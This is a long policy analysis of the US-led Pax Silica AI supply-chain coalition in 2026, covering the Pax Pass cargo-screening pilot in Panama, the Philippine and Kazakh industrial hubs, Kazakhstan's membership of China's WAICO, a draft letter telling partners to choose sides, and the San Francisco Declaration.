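Consistent paperwork can still be false, so the next check would be of the goods themselves. AI models would compare X-ray images and detailed photographs with the declaration to detect the wrong goods, the wrong quantity or a suspicious density. Shippers whose goods passed would qualify for a registry of trusted shippers. Customs authorities in participating countries would then process these shipments in a "Fast Lane", with approval completed before the container arrived.

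The system would also log everyone who handled the container, from the freight facility to the destination port. Each entry would carry a cryptographic signature that shows who made it and reveals later tampering. A dishonest warehouse could still sign a false entry, so the log's accuracy would depend on the inspections behind it.

The State Department wants to offer partners an alternative to a competitor's "insecure national transportation and logistics platform". It doesn't name the platform, but the description fits LOGINK, a Chinese state-backed system that ports use to share shipping data.

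The basic idea is sensible, because customs officers can't open every container and a good risk score helps them choose which to inspect. Panama is a slightly odd place to start, though, because finished AI chips are light and expensive and usually travel by air. The pilot would probably be more useful for bulky goods such as server racks, cooling equipment and minerals.

A wrong score might delay an honest company's cargo for days or let a smuggler through. Customs authorities would keep their legal responsibilities, but there is no complete public procedure for human review, correction or appeal, according to *Inside the Proposed $50 Million Silicon Highway* (2026), an article in Bureaucracy Times, a small news site that covers federal agencies.

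A private system in Panama also does some of the same work. The American company BigBear.ai and Panama's Narval Group announced a partnership in August 2025, through International Shipping Compliance. Their platform checks identities, vehicles and container seals on the land route between Panama's two coasts, and uses AI to find anomalies. By May 2026, BigBear.ai said Panama Transshipment Group had agreed to deploy it.

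One bidder asked the State Department whether Pax Pass would build on ISC's system or start afresh. The department replied in its *Questions and Answers* (2026) that the platform would connect to the many products that shippers, ports and customs already use. It named no preferred supplier, and Bureaucracy Times found no evidence that the companies behind ISC had applied for the money or that anyone had promised it to them.

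Another bidder asked what would happen if the company running the scoring system also had its own cargo to score. The department answered that applicants must disclose such conflicts and that it would put any safeguards in the terms of the award. Rival shippers' most important protection would therefore depend on a document that outsiders may not see until the work has begun.

### What the $50 million buys

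Officials became more cautious about the money over the summer. On 25 June, Helberg said that the United States "is committing $50 million in foreign assistance funding". On 12 August, the department announced that it "seeks to commit up to $50 million" and would work with Congress to do so, as quoted in PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*. Under the call for bids, the whole sum depends on the availability of funds.

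The federal grants website listed the program's estimated total funding as $0. Bureaucracy Times rightly treats this as a discrepancy that needs explaining, not as proof that the money is missing. The money is due to come from an existing CHIPS Act fund.

The U.S. Department of State told bidders in July that the $50 million covers the Panama pilot and a second phase in other countries, though Helberg told IANS it was a package "for Panama". Applicants had to propose how much to spend in Panama, so Panama's share isn't public.

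Only American companies, nonprofits and universities could apply for the money, so none of it will go directly to Panama's government. There would be one to three awards of $1 million to $50 million each. Recipients would build the system, connect it to existing customs and port software, and train local officials to use it. The department would reimburse costs but not pay a profit, and it expects someone other than the US government to fund the platform after the pilot.

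Panama seems to have limited influence over the design. The State Department must approve all foreign participants and would review each stage before the next one begins. It told bidders they didn't need to work in Spanish, although regional experience would count in their favor. It also asked them not to collect letters of interest from Panamanian companies, because it would not consider the letters.

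The department chose a cooperative agreement, a form of grant in which it stays closely involved, over a contract to buy the system. Its stated reason was that the platform should benefit Panama and the other partners as well as the United States. Under such an agreement, the organization that builds the platform could own it, while the department keeps a right to use it. A private American company might therefore own the software that several governments use to decide which cargo to trust.

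Applications closed on 20 August, eight days after the department's public announcement, although the department had been answering bidders' questions since July. It had refused to extend the deadline to 8 September. It planned for the project to start on 30 September and last about 24 months.

As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times could not verify that anyone had received an award or begun work. The site may have missed an award, but by early December there was no public sign that Pax Pass had handled any containers. The department expects to choose the second-phase countries about 12 months into the project, which means autumn 2027 at the earliest.

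The list of eligible countries shows that the Statement matters little here. The U.S. Department of State limited the project to 21 countries and economies, including Panama and the Philippines. Of these, 17 had joined Pax Silica by the end of June. The other four were Indonesia, Taiwan, Türkiye and Vietnam, none of which is known to have signed the Statement. Estonia, Armenia and Bahrain signed it but are not on the list.

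### The $250 million for investors

Pax Pass draws on the larger Pax Silica Fund. On 26 March 2026, the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into the fund and wanted private investors and sovereign wealth funds to invest alongside it. The investor consortium is supposed to finance mines, mineral processing, infrastructure and factories that support the chip supply chain.

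Helberg described the fund as "a really great way to leverage public dollars" at an event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A New Wave of Foreign Assistance*. The reasoning is that investors avoid some useful projects because the early risks are too high. If a government pays for a feasibility study or takes the first losses, the project may attract investors with much more money.

The fund has to attract other investors because $250 million doesn't pay for much of a supply chain. It is less than 1 percent of the cost of Stargate UAE, and one advanced chip factory can cost more than $10 billion. The fund should be judged by how much other investors add and whether they would have invested anyway.

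Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of the $250 million fund Congress had appropriated, or how much the State Department had committed or paid out. The department presents Pax Pass as a use of the fund, so the $50 million is probably part of the $250 million.

Pax Pass pays for software and training, which also makes it a strange first showcase for a fund that the department launched with talk of minerals and manufacturing. Some senators seem to want a clearer plan. In a document for the 2027 budget, the Senate Appropriations Committee calls on the department to produce a strategy covering Pax Silica, though this is committee guidance, not law.

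The US International Development Finance Corporation, a government agency that invests in poorer countries, made a bigger investment outside the fund. It put $600 million into the Orion Critical Mineral Consortium in 2026, according to Gabriela. Orion is considering investing in mining groups across Southeast Asia, including in the Philippines. An investment there could look like a success for Pax Silica, even though a different agency supplied the money.

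### The Foundry School

The Foundry School has come furthest of the four projects. Vice President Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio attended its official launch in Washington on 3 September 2026, according to the Philippine Embassy in Washington DC (2026). Stanford developed the curriculum, which covers how to build and run an advanced manufacturing company. Seven other American universities, including Arizona State and Vanderbilt, provide lectures.

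The program consists of 17 sessions across the eight campuses, taught by founders and chief executives from the United States and other Pax Silica countries. With an average of about two sessions per campus, it is so far closer to a lecture series than a school. It could help someone who wants to start a factory, but a technician who needs to learn how to maintain chip-testing machines would get little from it.

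All eight campuses are in the United States, so attending is expensive for Filipinos and Panamanians. The State Department said it "plans to support" participants from Pax Silica economies, again working with Congress. The Philippine embassy welcomed the school as a way to prepare the country's workforce but did not say how many places or how much funding there would be.

In June, Helberg said that Stanford and the department would write a curriculum that institutions in partner countries could teach themselves. This may be the more useful part of the program, because it could reach many more people at a lower cost. Bean sees a "desperate need" for better training in AI and would like the program to expand to poorer countries. The embassy's announcement names no Philippine university that has agreed to teach the course.

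### The hub at New Clark City

When the Philippines joined Pax Silica in April, it and the United States launched plans for the hub at New Clark City, in Tarlac province north of Manila. The hub was to be the first "AI-native industrial acceleration hub" under Pax Silica. In June, Helberg spoke of creating "a handful of such zones" in partner countries, and Kazakhstan is due to get one too.

The Philippines offered the land and signed the Pax Silica Declaration, but the declaration sets none of the terms for using the land. Smith (2026), in *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal*, writes that the two governments still have to decide how to run the hub, what its investors will owe, and what will happen to the people living there. Those decisions need a separate agreement between the two countries. The Statement, signed two months after the launch, doesn't help with any of them.

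The location makes the legal terms especially sensitive. Clark was once a staging post for the US military, and in 1991 the Philippine Senate rejected a treaty that would have kept American bases in the country. In May 2026, a dispute arose over US law and immunity at the hub, and the governments have yet to sign an agreement that would settle it. Smith rightly argues that a chip plant is not an air base and that Filipinos can challenge US terms without denying the threat from China. But who can sue a company, and in which country's courts, matters as much to factory workers as it did to people living near a base.

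The project's emphasis has also moved from data centers to manufacturing. That should suit the Philippines better, because a data center employs few people once it is running, while factories can use the country's long experience in packaging and testing chips.

The Philippine agency developing New Clark City says the hub could create more than 130,000 high-quality jobs, though the project has no signed agreement. Gabriela cites official statistics showing that the foreign investments recorded in the first quarter of 2026 were expected to create 13,108 jobs, about a tenth as many.

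Call centers and other outsourced office work, the industry AI is most likely to disrupt, employed more than 1.9 million Filipinos in 2025, so even 130,000 jobs would be small by comparison. Smith notes that these office jobs aren't interchangeable with jobs in a chip plant. He wants the government to explain which firms will hire, who will pay for training, and what Filipino suppliers will still be able to do if a foreign investor leaves.

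### Objections and protests

One of the more practical objections concerns electricity. Gabriela writes that coal generates 65 percent of the Philippines' electricity and that Filipinos pay the highest power prices in Southeast Asia. Gabriela expects new renewable plants to serve mineral processing and factories while households go on paying high prices. More generation could bring prices down, but that depends on who finances the grid and who gets the electricity first, and the two governments haven't published terms that specify either.

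She also fears that Pax Silica will speed up mining at the expense of farmers, indigenous people and the environment. Supporters of the plan argue that the Philippines, which has long exported raw ore, could gain more value by processing more of it at home, and Smith accepts this. But processing doesn't protect farmers whose land lies above the ore, and refineries can pollute too.

IBON, which published Gabriela's article, argues more broadly that attracting foreign factories isn't the same as building a domestic industry. The Philippines' decades of packaging chips for foreign firms support that argument. A better deal could require investors to train local engineers or buy from Filipino suppliers, but nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether the draft does.

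Opposition grew as President Trump's November visit to Manila approached. Demonstrators marched in Isabela, Baguio and Batac, a city in President Ferdinand Marcos Jr.'s home province. Human Rights Watch documented at least 245 arrests around the protests at the summit Trump attended, including arrests of journalists covering the protests. The Philippine Commission on Human Rights said its investigators were at first denied access to the detainees. On 19 November the broadcaster TV5 reported that 236 people had been released pending further investigation.

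The presidential palace invited students to submit a position paper on Pax Silica as a starting point for dialogue. The network of groups opposed to the project had already asked for the draft agreement, which would be more useful. Smith supports them because people can't comment meaningfully on an agreement they haven't read.

Before meeting Trump, Marcos said the hub was not on the agenda, and Trump left without a deal on it. Trump claimed to have concluded a major trade deal, but the Philippine ambassador to Washington told Reuters that nobody had signed anything and that the United States had made a broad offer to supply food and energy. The White House announced a separate cloud computing partnership that includes a plan to modernize the Philippine military's cloud.

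Philippine trade officials still aimed to sign a legal framework for the hub by the end of 2026. That left the public only a few weeks to debate it, unless the government published the draft or delayed the signing.

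## Kazakhstan and the draft letter on choosing sides

Like the Philippines, Kazakhstan brought minerals to Pax Silica and expected an industrial zone in return. It joined on 25 June 2026, according to Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO*, at a summit where Helberg announced an economic security zone in Kazakhstan. Three weeks later it signed the founding agreement of WAICO, the China-led organization for AI cooperation. By mid-August the State Department had drafted a letter warning the Statement's 35 signatories that they would have to choose between Pax Silica and WAICO.

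### Two signatures in three weeks

The zone is still mostly an announcement. Like the Philippine hub, it presumably needs a separate agreement with Washington.

Joining Pax Silica may help Kazakhstan before anyone builds anything. Three days after the accession, Alimzhanov (2026) called it "an investment signal" in *Kazakhstan’s Pax Silica Accession Bodes Well for Foreign Investment*. Foreign companies may trust a country more once it has Washington's backing, though the effect will fade if no projects follow.

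Kazakhstan did not treat signing the US statement as a commitment to work only with the United States on AI. In early July it joined the AI for Good Global Commission, a body linked to the UN's telecommunications agency. The commission's members include heads of state and executives from companies such as Nvidia and Amazon, according to Tanner and colleagues. On 16 July Zhaslan Madiyev, a deputy prime minister and minister for AI, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

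*Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026), in The Times of Central Asia, reports that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev also offered to host WAICO's first meeting in Astana, the Kazakh capital. He made the offer even though Kazakhstan had just joined an American coalition.

Kazakh officials call their foreign policy "multi-vector." They seek practical relations with competing powers and avoid aligning exclusively with any of them. Kazakhstan has followed this policy for decades, which is understandable for a landlocked country with Russia to the north and China to the east.

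### What Kazakhstan can supply

Kazakhstan is strong in energy and minerals but has no significant chip industry. The table lists what the country produces, according to The Times of Central Asia, alongside the usual industrial uses of those products.

| Material | Kazakhstan's position | Use in the AI supply chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uranium | About 40 percent of world mine output in 2025 | Fuel for reactors that supply electricity to data centers |
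| Tantalum | The Ulba Metallurgical Plant makes tantalum products | Capacitors, and thin films that stop copper wiring from contaminating the silicon in a chip |
| Beryllium | Ulba makes beryllium products | Springy copper alloys for connectors, and parts that carry heat away |
| Niobium | Ulba makes niobium products | Special alloys, some capacitors and superconducting devices |
| Copper, silver, aluminum | In production | Wiring, electrical contacts, power cables and cooling parts |
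| Gallium | A plant with a capacity of 15 tonnes a year is planned | Lasers for data links, radio chips and power electronics |

Uranium matters most today. Kazakhstan supplied 28 percent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactor operators in 2025, second only to Canada. But this trade predates Pax Silica, and American utilities can buy fuel without a joint declaration.

Gallium is closer to the original American worry about China. Chinese plants make nearly all the world's primary gallium, and Beijing has restricted exports before. The Kazakh mining company Eurasian Resources Group plans to produce gallium, backed by a long-term supply deal with Mitsubishi, and expects to make Kazakhstan the world's second-largest producer.

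A country could become the second-largest gallium producer with only 15 tonnes a year, while the world produces several hundred. The new plant would therefore help a few buyers, but China would remain dominant. AI processors are silicon chips, so a gallium shortage would first affect the equipment around them, such as optical links and power supplies.

Ulba may be the more valuable asset because it processes materials, and Pax Silica's members are weakest in processing. Kazakhstan also lies on the Middle Corridor, a trade route across the Caspian Sea that lets cargo reach Europe without crossing Russia.

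### What WAICO's members agree to

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025, and the founders signed its agreement a year later. Early counts of the founders range from 27 to 29, mostly because of differences in wording. Sputnik's *多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reported that Russia, China and "more than 25" other countries signed, which some readers could take as 27. The Chinese foreign ministry and AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) both put the total at 29.

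The 29 founders include Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and Serbia. Six of them belong to the RCC, a post-Soviet telecommunications body, which lists them in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. This brought the total to 37.

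WAICO's founding agreement is a treaty, which Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through article by article. WAICO is meant to make AI widely available, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, deal jointly with AI's risks, and establish a "non-discriminatory environment" for its development. It covers only civilian uses.

WAICO is meant to match countries that need AI services with countries that supply them, and to train people. It is also supposed to coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards, and to encourage open-source work. President Xi Jinping has promised AI training for developing countries, regional cooperation centers and an AI-powered weather warning system.

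Members have few firm duties. They pay annual contributions on a scale that the Council will base on the payment classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. All members sit on the Council, which tries to decide by consensus and otherwise needs two thirds of the members present and voting. A member can therefore be outvoted on a standard it doesn't want. Magliveras thinks WAICO could produce legally binding principles without a further treaty.

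With all 29 founders as members, a meeting would need 20 of them, and as few as 14 could then pass a decision. Magliveras puts the figure at 13, but two thirds of 20 is 13.3. He is right that the numbers look strange at the start, because the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, and two members would then make a quorum. He warns that one of them could then decide alone, but this would be possible only if the other abstained.

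Specialists disagree about how much WAICO matters. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, thinks it seems mostly to bring together things China already does with individual countries. She expects Chinese norms to spread more through Chinese infrastructure and models than through documents. Her comments appear in the institute's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026).

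Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19, writing in the same collection, is more worried. He argues that organizations gain influence by training officials, setting standards and building networks, and that WAICO's members may later promote China's approach in older, more influential bodies. If he is right, Washington has a reason to care who joins, even if WAICO's own programs achieve little.

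### Only Kazakhstan is in both

Reuters was right to name only Kazakhstan as a member of both groups. Wikipedia has listed Singapore as a member of WAICO, but Singapore is not on the full list of 37 signatories in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. On 13 September, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* still described Kazakhstan as the only country in both. Singapore could have joined since then, but is not known to have done so.

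The error is easy to make because so many of Singapore's neighbors signed. By the end of July, WAICO included seven of the 11 members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Singapore and the Philippines, the two that belong to Pax Silica, had not joined, nor had Thailand and Timor-Leste.

Kazakhstan is the only one of the Statement's 29 known or probable signatories on the WAICO list. It is harder to rule out WAICO members among the six unidentified signatories, because Reuters was comparing WAICO with Pax Silica and would not have counted a country that had signed only the Statement and then joined WAICO.

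### The letter

In *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, Martina (2026) reported on the draft for Reuters on 14 August after seeing it and speaking to an unnamed US official. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not find out when the State Department planned to send it or whether the wording might still change.

The draft letter tells governments that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and urges them to "choose deliberately". It calls signing the Pax Silica Declaration "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", and says a government that signs can't also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". A government that did both would be excluded from the American coalition.

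The draft letter does not name China, but the official did. The official said Washington wanted partners to understand that "you can't have it both ways", and found it hard to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative with "a competing vision for AI". According to Martina, the United States hopes that making countries choose will deny China the resources it needs to build the most advanced AI.

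The letter reflected thinking Helberg had expressed around the time Pax Silica began. He told Politico, in a remark quoted by Gizmodo, that aligned economic security policies could "basically block China's Belt and Road Initiative", a program to build and finance infrastructure abroad. He wanted to deny China the ability to buy ports, highways and logistics corridors. Xi had launched the overland part of the initiative in Astana in 2013, so Kazakhstan was always going to be a difficult partner for a Pax Silica with this aim.

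### Do the texts support it?

Neither American text forbids other memberships. The table compares them with the WAICO agreement.

| Point | WAICO agreement | Pax Silica Declaration | The Statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal form | Treaty | Non-binding | Non-binding |
| Money owed | Annual contributions | None | None |
| Leaving | At least a year's written notice | No procedure | No procedure |
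| Minerals | Not among the listed functions | Partnerships on refining and supply | Joint research on production |
| Joining other groups | Open to all states, with no criteria for members | No ban | No ban |

The drafters are in an awkward position because they want a political declaration to take priority over a treaty. Once WAICO's agreement is in force and Kazakhstan has ratified it, Kazakhstan will have legal duties to WAICO, including paying dues, but it has none to Pax Silica. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, thinks the letter was meant to make up for Pax Silica being non-binding. But one government can't do that with a letter, because the other signatories would have to agree to any new duty.

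The drafters' condition also has two parts, since another initiative must both duplicate Pax Silica and conflict with it. WAICO duplicates rather little of Pax Silica, the declaration the letter is about. It has more in common with the Statement, since both cover skills, the use of AI and open models.

The Pax Silica Declaration and WAICO's aims could conflict. The declaration gives trusted partners better access to technology, while WAICO's members want an environment that doesn't discriminate, and export controls discriminate by design. For example, if WAICO matched Kazakhstan with a Chinese company to run a data center that used American chips, the US government would reasonably want to know who could enter the building and use the machines.

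But that would be a conflict over a particular project. The signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration already intend to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, so an American official could object to the data center without objecting to WAICO. The Times of Central Asia takes a similar view. It finds Washington's concern understandable and asks what Kazakhstan has agreed to do through WAICO and whether this affects any specific Pax Silica project.

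### The wrong list of addressees

The State Department addressed the draft to the Statement's signatories, but the draft's argument is about the Pax Silica Declaration. Martina describes the 35 as members of Pax Silica plus other countries that want to cooperate with Washington on AI. Italy had joined Pax Silica by the time of the report, so about 11 of the 35 had signed only the Statement.

The letter's central sentence doesn't apply to those governments, because Estonia, Armenia and Bahrain can't break a commitment attached to a declaration they never signed. At most, they could read the letter as a warning not to join WAICO if they hope to enter Pax Silica later. They would also have less to lose than members, who get access to shared investment opportunities. Martina describes what the Statement's signatories agreed to as symbolic, a "common purpose" and a "shared vision".

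The European Union signed the Pax Silica Declaration but probably not the Statement, so, oddly, it would not receive a letter about what its own signature means. Perhaps the department used its longest list of friendly governments. It may also have wanted to reach countries before they joined either group, which would be a more sensible reason. The list of addressees makes it more likely that Kazakhstan signed the Statement, since a warning prompted by Kazakhstan would make little sense if Kazakhstan didn't receive it.

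Whatever the texts allow, the State Department can enforce the letter in practice by no longer inviting a government to Pax Silica meetings, leaving it out of funding or dropping plans for a zone. Kazakhstan would mainly lose possible future benefits rather than existing ones. It could keep selling uranium to American utilities, and Eurasian Resources Group could still sell gallium to Mitsubishi.

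The threat is also poorly suited to denying China resources. WAICO's agreement has no known provision on minerals, so Kazakhstan could leave and still sell China as much copper and uranium as before. If Washington expelled Kazakhstan from Pax Silica, American officials would have less influence over where those minerals go.

American policy toward other WAICO members was less strict. Indonesia, Malaysia and Cambodia, all WAICO founders, have binding trade deals with the United States that cover critical minerals. Indonesia and Vietnam were also listed as eligible for Pax Pass, the shipping platform, although the department drew up that list before either signed the WAICO agreement. It would be strange for a country that joined WAICO to keep a binding minerals deal with Washington but lose its place in a non-binding coalition.

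### The replies

China's embassy in Washington told Reuters that it opposed politicizing trade and technology. "Such actions will only stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests," a spokesperson said. China has itself used its hold over critical minerals to retaliate against American tariffs, and in August it was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models.

The Kazakh embassy did not respond to Reuters, and the State Department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". No other signatory of the Statement is known to have commented publicly, which is unsurprising because the letter may never be sent.

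The Emirates had hinted at their view before the draft became public. During the June summit, Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, described his country's goal as "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). He used the American term "trusted", but under his wording the Emirates would still decide whom to trust. Sharaf also argued that the United States needs other countries to use its technology to keep its global position, which would make the dependence mutual.

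Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who advises companies on political risk, calls Pax Silica "good" and "overdue" in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), but he is skeptical of the ultimatum. He points out that many governments already worry about depending too much on the United States, and asks why they should bet on Trump's policies when those "might not have staying power".

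### The case for belonging to both

Pax Silica and WAICO each offer Kazakhstan something the other lacks. Pax Silica might bring Western and Japanese money into processing plants. WAICO offers training, Chinese technology and a seat in an organization that will discuss standards. Kazakhstan has minerals and ambitions in AI services, so it could use all of these, and nobody has yet shown that accepting one would prevent it from using another responsibly.

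Blablová adds that China may look like the steadier partner. She cites Washington's confusing and quickly changing rules, including the June restrictions on Anthropic's models. A government that lost access in June has a good reason to keep a second supplier. Beijing has also considered restricting its own models, which makes China look less steady by comparison and gives governments more reason to have two suppliers.

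Open models also make the choice less complete than the drafters suggest. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, points out in the CEIAS collection that Chinese laboratories release increasingly capable models openly. A country can use them without joining WAICO, so keeping it out of WAICO won't keep it away from Chinese AI. The open release of these models also makes WAICO membership less valuable.

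The argument against dual membership is strongest where technology can leak or a foreign supplier can gain control. Blablová notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones. SESEC's report leaves open whether WAICO's members will have a real say or end up with Chinese-led standards. If Kazakhstan built its public services and networks to those standards, changing suppliers later would be expensive, and Pax Silica's members might hesitate to connect their systems to Kazakhstan's.

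Washington already had a better approach from its dealings with the Emirates, which agreed to cut their AI ties with China and accept audits as part of a deal for particular chips. The conditions were strict, but the Emirates badly wanted the chips, and inspectors could check compliance with at least some of the conditions. The draft letter would demand a political break from Kazakhstan without offering it anything new. It would also treat a training seminar in Shanghai the same as a Chinese company with access to restricted American processors.

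### What happened to the letter

The State Department is not known to have sent the letter in any form. It may have delivered the message privately, or American diplomats may have raised the subject with Astana without using the draft. On 21 August, The Times of Central Asia wrote that the department had not publicly adopted the draft's position. In September, Azattyq Asia wrote that Kazakhstan was reportedly under pressure to decide, and RFE/RL wrote that Washington was "signaling" that dual membership might not be possible. In November, the United States sought firmer promises from a smaller group of partners.

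No country is known to have left either group by early December. Kazakhstan was still among the 26 signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration counted in October. This is weak evidence of continued involvement, since a government that loses interest or stops receiving invitations may still be counted as a signatory.

No country could have completed a formal withdrawal from WAICO by December, because the agreement requires at least a year's notice and the first countries signed only in July. But a government that has signed and not yet ratified can more easily leave by making clear that it won't ratify. Under the general law of treaties, that ends its obligation not to defeat the treaty's purpose. If Kazakhstan has not ratified the agreement, it could also delay, telling Washington truthfully that it is not yet a member while telling Beijing that it still intends to become one.

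## The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026

The August draft letter would have made the same demand of all 35 signatories of the Statement. Helberg then convened a smaller group at a Pax Silica "Founders Retreat" in San Francisco, where ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity on 15 November. They agreed to protect the technologies and infrastructure behind advanced AI, and they plan to set up five working groups.

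### Eight partners or nine

Nine governments joined the United States in signing the declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on the State Department's press release, lists them as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

The lower number comes from the *Financial Times*, which reported the agreement the same day. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) repeated the *Financial Times* count of nine governments in all. That count almost certainly omits Singapore. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) summarized the same *Financial Times* story in *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* and listed every signatory except Singapore. But Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*,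 and Alsaidi (2026), relaying Reuters in *U.S., nine partners sign deal to secure AI technology supply chains*, both include Singapore among the ten.

Some headlines may have added to the confusion. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) also adds up to ten nations, but a hurried reader could take it to mean eight partners.

The ten are the first ten governments to sign the Pax Silica Declaration. Seven of them appear in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the “Pax Silica Summit”* (2025), and the other three joined soon afterwards. Sweden, the eleventh, did not sign in San Francisco. The State Department therefore seems to have invited governments by date of joining and counted the three later signatories as founders.

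### What the ten want to protect

The State Department says the declaration concerns "Super Intelligence (SI)" rather than AI. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for AI that outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. The officials probably mean something looser, since the signatories also plan to promote the use of SI in ordinary industries, and Reuters and Bloomberg wrote about AI.

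The signatories define two kinds of asset. The first is sensitive technology, which covers goods, software, materials, components, manufacturing capabilities and knowledge. A technology qualifies if its theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by a hostile actor could provide a significant military or intelligence advantage, create undue economic leverage, or put national or economic security at risk.

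The military test is fairly narrow, but the economic ones are not. Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers use to print circuits. A hostile buyer of those companies would gain economic leverage, so photoresist probably qualifies. But a government could use similar reasoning to protect almost any profitable industry from a foreign takeover.

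The second kind is critical infrastructure, such as ports, transport and energy networks, communications systems, and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The signatories worry about disruption, hostile control, and "unauthorised exposure of data" that flows through these systems. A port that works perfectly could still be a concern if its software lets a foreign company see what is being shipped and to whom.

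These definitions are progress since January, when Helberg could describe little more than conversations about them. Ten governments now agree on the categories, but they still have to decide which machines, materials and ports belong in them.

### The five working groups

Times of Oman lists the subjects of the five groups. The State Department hasn't explained them in much detail, so the comments on what each group might do are partly guesswork.

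1. **Pro-innovation policy frameworks.** This group takes up the Statement's first priority. It could compare national AI laws and look for rules that make a product hard to sell in several countries.
2. **Adoption of SI across key economic sectors.** The group would presumably share experience of using advanced AI in industries such as health care or manufacturing.
3. **Supply chain cooperation across the SI technology stack.** The obvious work here is to find inputs that come from only one or two suppliers and arrange alternatives.
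4. **Safe harbours and supply chain security hubs.** Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes these as secure hubs for investment and supply, and Bureaucracy Times calls them secure industrial hubs. That sounds like the zones planned for the Philippines and Kazakhstan, but neither country signed the declaration.
5. **SI security and resilience.** This group would probably deal with theft, cyberattacks and recovery after a disruption.

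The first two groups focus on promoting AI, while the other three focus mainly on protecting it. The signatories want all five to coordinate policies and cooperate in practice on shared aims.

It is unclear how or when the groups will do this. Some reports say that the declaration "establishes" them, but the Indian agency's account and Bureaucracy Times both call them proposed. Accounts of the text mention no chair, budget, voting rule, first meeting or deadline for results. Bureaucracy Times adds that Congress and the public have no stated way to evaluate what the groups achieve.

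### No immediate trade restrictions

The declaration imposes no tariffs or trade bans and creates no treaty-like legal duties, as Radar Digital confirms. The signatories want stronger enforcement of "national policies" that protect technology and infrastructure, so each government still decides what to restrict. Alsaidi lists coordinated export controls among the aims of Pax Silica as a whole, but any new control would need a separate decision.

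The United States took such a decision four days after the signing, when the new BIS rule on advanced chips took effect. BIS did not need the declaration to issue the rule, which included an extra license requirement for Singapore even though Singapore had signed.

Predictability is part of what partners want from Washington. *Deputy foreign minister attends Pax Silica Summit* (Ahn, 2026) reports that South Korea's second vice foreign minister, Kim Jin-a, called for "a stable and predictable business environment" at the June summit. The San Francisco signatories promised vigilance on one another's behalf, but they are not reported to have promised any warning before one of them changes its export rules.

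### Compared with the Statement

| Point | The Statement, June 2026 | San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signatories | 35 | 10 |
| Purpose | Encourage investment in AI and rules that favor innovation | Protect the technology and infrastructure behind advanced AI |
| Typical wording | "pro-growth", "trusted partnership" | "shared endeavour", "aligned partners" |
| Main duties | Support helpful policies, plan joint research, explore joint exports | Safeguard sensitive assets together, enforce national rules more strongly, reduce risky dependencies |
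| Machinery | None | Five proposed working groups |
| Deadline | None | None reported |
| Legal force | Non-binding | Non-binding |
| China | Not named, and only "fair competition" hints at it | Not named, but the signatories object to economic coercion and non-market practices |

The new declaration has more in common with the *Pax Silica Declaration* of December 2025 than with the Statement. It brings back defensive aims that the Statement left out, such as reducing dependencies and guarding against outside control. The ten governments took these aims further and devoted one of five working groups to the Statement's interest in innovation.

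The duties also differ in potential cost. A government can keep most of the Statement's promises by paying for research or praising innovation. Protecting infrastructure from hostile control could mean rejecting a Chinese bid for a port terminal and accepting a lower one from another buyer. The declaration doesn't require this, but a government that accepted the Chinese bid would be expected to explain its decision to the other nine.

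The Emirates' new promises are probably weaker than those they had already made to get American chips. According to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026), Israeli officials describe the declaration as a step toward "Collaborative Sovereignty". The term means that countries protect their technological capabilities together and rely less on outside suppliers. It avoids Helberg's objection to digital sovereignty, because a government can keep using the popular word "sovereignty" while buying American technology.

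### China's answer

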